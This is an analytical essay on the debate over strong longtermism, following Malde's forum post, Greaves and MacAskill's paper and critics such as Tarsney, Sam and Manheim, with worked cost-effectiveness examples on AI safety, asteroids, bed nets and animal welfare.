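Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are long futures full of misery, so Greaves and MacAskill argue that, under maximin, only avoiding those futures would matter. Malde doesn't mention that they find maximin implausible. Maximin also supports longtermism less than they suggest. A grant that cuts the chance of a terrible future from 0.1% to 0.099% leaves that future possible, and so does a grant for bed nets. The two grants' worst cases are equally bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

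Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Greaves and MacAskill say this makes preventing catastrophes more important. Malde explains the effect by saying that value rises more slowly as total welfare grows, but ordinary expected utility theory also allows that kind of risk aversion.

A donor could instead be cautious about whether their *own* gift makes a difference. This caution does favour bed nets, because most long-term grants will probably achieve nothing. Greaves and MacAskill call it inappropriate for an altruist. They add that it would have to be extreme to change the result, since they expect the best long-term option to be at least ten times better.

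Their main argument may fail if extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good long future +1 and a terrible one −1, and that survival has a 70% chance of leading to the good future and a 30% chance of leading to the terrible one. Expected utility gives survival a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A risk-weighted calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by some function of its probability. If that function is the square, survival is worth −1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02, slightly less than extinction.

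Richard Pettigrew argued in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022) that risk-sensitive theories don't recommend the usual longtermist projects and can sometimes recommend hastening extinction. So Malde was right to doubt that the 2019 paper had settled the matter. But in the example above, the answer still depends on the far future, so the example is more awkward for people who want to prevent extinction than for AL.

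### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Someone who accepts expected utility theory still faces the problem of fanaticism, one of the two objections Malde thought sound. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one.

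Malde took his version of the worry from Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020). Tarsney asks whether the future grows in importance faster than our ability to influence it fades. He assumes total utilitarianism, precise probabilities and expected value, and tries to choose empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. In his main example, a project makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. After that, there is a constant yearly chance, *r*, that something else wipes out the difference the project made. In one of his two models, humanity settles space, so the value of each year grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing.

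The final version of Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, published in *Synthese* in 2023, compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, at $3,000 per life saved and 30 years per life. The long-term project would pay for 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that the project lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of that fraction, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the paper's space model, the long-term project is still better if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one in 7,400 per year.

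Without space settlement, the same reduction in risk is worth much less. If ten billion people live on Earth, the difference would have to last 50 million years on average to match the supplements. But Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that spending $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. At that rate, the difference would only have to last a century. Tarsney cites other estimates that imply reductions from 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷, and warns against taking any of them too seriously.

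His conclusion, which Thornley describes as mixed, is that people who maximise expected value should probably be longtermists, but that on some plausible views of the world their reasons depend on minute probabilities. Malde lists four that matter in the model:

- the chance that we can steer between attractor states
- the chance of large-scale space settlement if we survive
- the chance that settlers build "Dyson spheres", using the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of digital minds, instead of living on planets as in a "space opera"
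- the chance that the future is stable.

Malde also reports Tarsney's suggestion that we should be longtermists about thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions. Malde doesn't count this as an objection, but it is hard to reconcile with the billion-year future in the 2019 paper.

Greaves and MacAskill replied in 2021, in part, that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks. A series of gambles can begin with a certain, modest benefit, then at each step lower the probability very slightly and make the prize much bigger, until only a minute chance of an astronomical prize remains. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the first gamble to the last must refuse one of these steps, however large the increase in the prize. They call this timidity, and it leads to extreme caution in some cases.

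Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the relevant probabilities aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and we don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. Their estimate for AI safety amounts to at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe for $1 billion, which is ten times the cycling risk. They are less confident that this argument works for individuals. If $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, then a $10,000 gift lowers it by one in 100 billion. (The paper gives one in 10 billion, which would be correct if the larger sum were $1 billion.) They can't find everyday decisions that clearly depend on such small probabilities, though they suspect that our intuitions about them are unreliable.

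This is awkward for the version Malde defended, because its main example was one person with $10,000. The argument about society is vulnerable too, because it depends on the one-in-100,000 guess. By Tarsney's deliberately cautious figure, spending $1 billion has only a one-in-50-billion chance of preventing extinction, so a government that spent it would have almost as small a chance of success as the individual donor.

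### Moral uncertainty

A commenter on Malde's post suggested that moral uncertainty was a further problem for longtermism and other views. Malde replied that it tends to help longtermism if we maximise expected choiceworthiness. This method scores each option under every moral theory we take seriously, weights each score by our confidence in the theory, and adds them up. The stakes in the far future are so large under total utilitarianism that it can determine which option scores highest, even if we think the theory is probably false. Malde cited a paper that reaches this conclusion about population ethics, but said he had read only the abstract.

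The commenter was mainly concerned with asymmetric views, on which creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. They argued that influential organisations in effective altruism had neglected these views. One example they gave was the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had argued that if creating happy people is neutral, then creating someone with a wonderful life is no better than creating someone whose life is barely worth living, which seems absurd. The commenter pointed out that some published asymmetric theories avoid this result.

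Asymmetric views can also imply enormous stakes in the far future, but these stakes count against survival. Suppose a fraction *m* of future lives is miserable and the rest are happy to the same degree. Total utilitarianism gives the average life a value of 1 − 2*m*, and a simple asymmetric view gives it −*m*. If we have equal confidence in both views, and they use the same scale, the total is proportional to 1 − 3*m*. Survival then counts as good only if fewer than a third of future lives are miserable. Giving suffering extra weight would lower that limit.

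Malde's reply also brings back fanaticism in another form. Someone who is 99% sure that the empty future after extinction is no loss would still have to act as if it were a loss, because they give the remaining 1% to a theory on which a thousand times as much is at stake. A reader who already distrusts acting on small chances of huge stakes has no reason to accept this argument.

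## Present suffering, animals and practical decisions

Malde grants that strong longtermism implies that longtermists should not concern themselves with current suffering. He says people may be justified in finding this repugnant, and admits that it makes him uneasy too.

He then offers two mitigations. First, longtermists may relieve suffering as a by-product. Faster economic growth, which the economist Tyler Cowen thinks may be the most important long-term goal, should lift people out of poverty. But Malde concedes that reducing existential risk, longtermists' main focus, doesn't seem to do this. Second, the thesis is only about how best to spend the next dollar. Because returns diminish, he thinks it unlikely that longtermists should want *everyone* to work on existential risk.

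### What a by-product is worth

A commenter told Malde that the charge that longtermism is repugnant didn't need an answer, since nobody rejects a doctor's theory of liver disease because it means drinking less. But the commenter also thought the by-product answer failed. They argued that adopting longtermism must lead to more relief of current suffering, the same amount, or less. More is unlikely, because people who care about suffering should already have funded any project that relieves more of it for the same money. If the amount stays the same, the thesis makes no difference to the decision, so we can ignore it. The remaining possibility is that longtermism leads to less relief of current suffering, which was the original complaint.

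Suppose a donor can give $1 million either to the best near-term charity, which would relieve 100 units of suffering, or to a growth project, which would relieve 30 and also improve the far future. Choosing the growth project would leave 70 more units of present suffering unrelieved, compared with 100 if the project relieved none. This loss disappears only if the growth project also relieves 100 units, and then a donor with no interest in the far future would have as much reason to fund it as the charity. No reply from Malde appears under the comment.

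The argument assumes that the money would otherwise go to the best near-term charity. As Alex HT pointed out in a comment on David Manheim's *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021), most people spend nothing on extreme poverty. If our donor would otherwise have spent the money on a yacht, the 30 units are a gain.

Malde may also have conceded too much about existential risk. Carl Shulman, who has spent his career on it, commented on the same essay that he probably wouldn't have entered the field when he did if he hadn't thought it much better than GiveWell's top charities at saving people *already alive*. We can check this using Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, assuming the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now living. If the risk is 0.1%, their cautious figure, the money saves 80,000 of those people in expectation,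 at $12,500 each. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000. If the risk is 1%, the low end of the expert range, AI safety costs $1,250 per life saved, which is less than bed nets even if we count only people alive today. The two cost the same if the risk is about 0.3%.

The guess about the $1 billion could be far off, and a lower chance of dying in a catastrophe does little to help someone who is hungry today. Still, the by-product of this work could be large.

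### How far the current margin extends

Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney address this question by distinguishing two versions of the view. Minimal longtermism is the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more into reducing a few technological risks. This might take less than 2% of world GDP. Expansive longtermism is the view that many kinds of project can greatly improve the far future, and that far-future effects matter most in nearly every decision. On this view, both claims would probably stay true for decades even if more than half of world GDP went to such work. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument establishes only the minimal version.

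They illustrate the question of resources with a simple model. Society can spend on present consumption or on reducing existential risk, and each doubling of spending on either adds the same amount of value. Risk reduction now gets 0.001% of world GDP. Let *R* be how many times more good the next dollar does there than in the hands of someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone $500 a year would take 4% of world GDP, which is 4,000 times the current spending on risk, so the best share for risk reduction works out as

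*R* / (*R* + 4,000)

| *R* | Best share of world GDP |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 71% |

In the last row, each person would have about $3,570 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. Malde, commenting on Manheim's essay, was open to a ratio in the thousands. At 4,000, the formula gives half of world GDP, so on his own numbers, his appeal to the current margin is much less reassuring than it seems.

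Spending a large share of resources on the long-term future needn't make people today miserable. Greaves and Tarsney describe one future in which most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and get little healthcare. In another, good opportunities for narrow safety work soon run out, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and a prosperous, contented population. They find the bleak future somewhat less plausible because real people would burn out or rebel. That is a reason to doubt that such a society could last, but not a way to judge whether it would treat the present generation fairly.

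### Animals and artificial minds

Malde complained that Greaves and MacAskill don't mention non-human animals in the 2019 paper. He wondered whether they wanted to sound less strange to other academics. Farmed animals might disappear if cultivated meat (grown from cells) becomes cheap enough. But wild animals vastly outnumber people, and he thought they would probably exist for a long time.

Malde suggested moral circle expansion, or getting people to take the interests of more kinds of beings into account, which Tobias Baumann had proposed as a longtermist project. Malde connected it to attractor states because a future constitution might protect animals or leave them out, and either arrangement could last a very long time. He wasn't sure anyone knows how to bring about such a change.

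He also suggested that the extinction of farmed and wild animals might be good, since factory farming causes great suffering and some people think wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. He thought cultivated meat could end animal farming and mass sterilisation could in theory end wild populations, though he didn't know whether sterilisation was feasible or what other effects it would have. Even if some animals have good lives, he thought it might be better to "err on the side of caution" and let them die out, leaving more room for beings with a greater capacity for well-being, such as humans.

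Caution seems to be a reason to wait instead, because extinction is permanent. If we don't know whether most wild lives are good, waiting gives us time to find out. Waiting prolongs suffering if those lives are bad, but Malde himself says that we could drive wild animals extinct later, at least until we take animals into space.

Aird had also noticed that the paper left animals out, but he thought Malde's alternative was too narrow. He said the future might contain far more artificial minds than animals. If people become digital, they won't need to farm anything, and they might settle space without bringing wildlife. Aird also objected that Malde considered only suffering, when happiness, freedom and staying alive might matter for non-humans too. He thought it was too early to be confident that wild lives are bad. Brian Tomasik, a pioneer of the subject, gives special weight to suffering,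 and Aird suspected that this had shaped the early arguments. Aird is vegan, but he wasn't practically certain that any non-human animal matters morally. Malde thanked him and hoped to respond later. Elsewhere in the thread, Malde repeated that making animals extinct seemed safer than taking them into space.

The 2021 revision addresses Aird's complaint more than Malde's. Greaves and MacAskill now use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. In the scenarios they cite, including digital minds raises the number of lives in a future confined to Earth from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. They discuss animals in a footnote, where they acknowledge that work against factory farming might be more cost-effective than bed nets but set it aside to avoid comparing species.

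That omission could change some of the results. With 10¹⁸ future people, asteroid detection does about 12 times as much good as bed nets, so an animal charity that did more than 12 times as much good as bed nets would also do more good than asteroid detection.

Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about moral circle expansion. Talented people have been trying to change human values for thousands of years, in many competing directions, and it isn't clear what would make a moral improvement permanent in the way extinction is. Any estimate of the benefits would be mostly subjective, but they note MacAskill's point that an estimate low enough to rule out moral circle expansion would be just as subjective.

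### From the best option to everyday choices

The longest dispute in the thread began when Sam, who posts as weeatquince, suggested it was also a misconception that someone had made a thorough case for strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill had argued for AL, a claim about which options are best. Sam thought that people on the forum usually meant colloquial longtermism (CL), roughly the view that in most ethical choices we can focus primarily on far-future effects. Sam suspected that longtermism was roughly correct but said nobody had argued for CL with any rigour.

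Sam saw two gaps between the claims. First, the actions that are best for the next century may also be best for the far future. AL would then be true, but we could choose well by studying nearer, more predictable effects. Second, estimating the expected effects of each option may be a bad way to make decisions.

To illustrate the first gap, Sam proposed making the best possible plan for the next 10¹⁰⁰ years, then for 10⁵⁰, 100,000 and 1,000 years, and seeing when the plan changes. Sam, who had worked with governments on long-term planning, guessed that it would start to differ significantly only at about 50 to 100 years, or perhaps later for a philanthropist. Similarly, someone leaving a house in Britain for Oslo starts out much like someone leaving for Australia, by booking a ticket and getting to the airport.

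Malde called this a suspicious convergence, meaning that it would be an unlikely coincidence if the best option for one goal were also the best for a quite different one. This is a fair response to someone who says bed nets happen to be the best way to improve the year 10,000. It works less well against Sam, because a disaster that kills everyone is terrible over either period. The plans differ in cases like the ones Shulman mentions, such as refuges that wouldn't prevent a catastrophe but would let a few people survive it. These refuges do little for most people alive today but could matter enormously to their descendants.

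Malde also argued that reasons matter even when they lead to the same plan. A shorttermist might support cultivated meat because it spares animals now, while a longtermist might support it because people who stop eating animals may start to care about them. If giving up meat turned out not to change anyone's attitudes, the longtermist should reconsider. Malde concluded that AL should push us towards CL. The example shows that someone needs to keep checking the long-term reasoning, but not that everyone should do so in most of their choices. Aird suggested a division of labour in which, if near-term effects turned out to be a good guide, most people could use them while a few kept checking that they still were. He thought near-term effects probably weren't a good guide, but he wasn't very confident.

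On the second gap, Sam contrasted longtermism with the case for global health, where GiveWell relies on more than expected value. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was at first sceptical that donations do more good in poor countries. People like him are persuaded partly by better evidence from charities there, the agreement of people they respect, and successes such as the eradication of smallpox. Sam thought longtermists had nothing comparable, apart from the argument that preventing extreme risks is good in very many possible futures. Sam admitted that supporters of global health might have looked for extra reasons after longtermists began to win on expected value.

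A commenter named Max replied that longtermists rarely make important decisions from a single expected-value estimate. He said that avoiding extinction has support from common sense and many moral views, and has precedents in research on nuclear winter and the search for asteroids. He also separated three levels of decision, from lowest to highest: choosing an action, choosing methods and institutions for making such choices, and deciding how to judge those methods. He argued that long-run effects should guide us at the highest level, even if the method we pick for a particular decision doesn't include them.

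Max's position is easier to defend than CL, but it is a different claim. Someone could accept it and still spend nearly all their time thinking about near-term effects.

Greaves and Tarsney later reached a conclusion close to Sam's about how many decisions the standard argument covers. A transport minister can't legally spend the rail budget on AI safety, and someone choosing breakfast doesn't have the option of negotiating an arms treaty. They also consider a "many levers" argument for the expansive view, which they call suggestive but inconclusive. A good breakfast makes you slightly more productive, which slightly affects economic growth and, through it, the far future. This effect could outweigh the taste of the food if the stakes are astronomical, but it may not matter if reducing existential risk is only 10 or 100 times better than bed nets.

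### From value to duty

Malde's own paraphrase of AL used the word "ought", which helped to make the issue less clear. He noted in brackets that it assumes we should do whatever has the best consequences. Later in the post, he said that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists.

The revised definition doesn't close Sam's first gap. Greaves and MacAskill believe that starting with the near future would be a less effective way to search for the best options, but say they "will not argue" for this. They even allow that bed nets might be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely.

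Malde told Sam that the paper also defends deontic strong longtermism, the version about duty. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill argue for it in two steps:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition is in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions we face today are like this.

So in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option, which, by the claim about value, will be near-best for the far future. To support the first step, they point to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, leave their families or risk their lives. The second step is most plausible for money someone has already decided to give away. They say less about how much to give, but they do say that people in rich countries are nowhere near any reasonable limit.

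They deny that this could justify atrocities, because some prohibitions may be nearly absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve the same long-term good. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

The objection about tiny benefits to many people has more force here. When defending AL, they could say that anyone who would save Alice instead of holding the lottery is talking about duty, but the claim they are now defending is itself about duty. They reply that a Briton in the Second World War could have a duty to fight even though this barely changed any other individual's prospects. But, as they acknowledge after a referee's comment, nobody in their examples has to give up the chance to save many identified people, as a donor choosing between long-term work and a hospital might. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers which option to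 choose but not how to find it, so Sam's second gap remains.

### A weaker longtermism

In August 2021, Manheim proposed giving up strong longtermism. Exponential discounting makes a candy bar today worth more than everything that happens after the next 10,000 years. Without discounting, the future seems to outweigh any present sacrifice. He suggested giving the near term and the entire long-term future roughly equal weight. He admitted this wasn't rigorous, but said it would still call for far more work on existential risk than anyone was doing.

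Suppose the whole future counts as much as the eight billion people alive now, as on Manheim's weighting. This doubles the value of preventing extinction, so on the earlier AI figures, AI safety beats bed nets if the risk is above about 0.16%. For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of a large impact this century at one in 150 million. They estimate that finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion and cut the extinction risk from such an impact by 5%. Even if an impact would kill everyone and the project prevented 5% of those expected deaths, it would save only about three living people in expectation, or the equivalent of about five with the future included. Bed nets would save 300,000 for the same money. So the choice between weak and strong longtermism matters a great deal for some projects and hardly at all for others.

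Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that any utilitarian argument could produce a weight of about half. He thought it more honest to admit that part of us cares about galaxies and part of us cares about ice cream. Thornley, recalling a talk by Ord, pointed out that giving the near term and the far future equal weight doesn't mean splitting the budget equally between them. Suppose one project scores 10 for the far future and 0 for the near term, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 on both. Splitting the money between the first two scores 5 on each, so someone who weights the two equally should give everything to the third project.

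Manheim had named Ord and MacAskill as typical defenders of the strong view, and both corrected him. Ord said he wasn't a proponent of it, at least as the earlier draft of the paper defined it. He compared being a longtermist to being an environmentalist, who doesn't think the environment is all that matters. MacAskill said his next book would defend only the weaker view. He added that Greaves "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism", that the two of them had written the paper for academic philosophers, and that he had suggested changing "defend" to "explore the case for". In March, Sam had told Malde to expect researchers at their institute to be less certain than forum readers might assume.

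Manheim edited his post. In their 2025 volume, Greaves and colleagues describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time".
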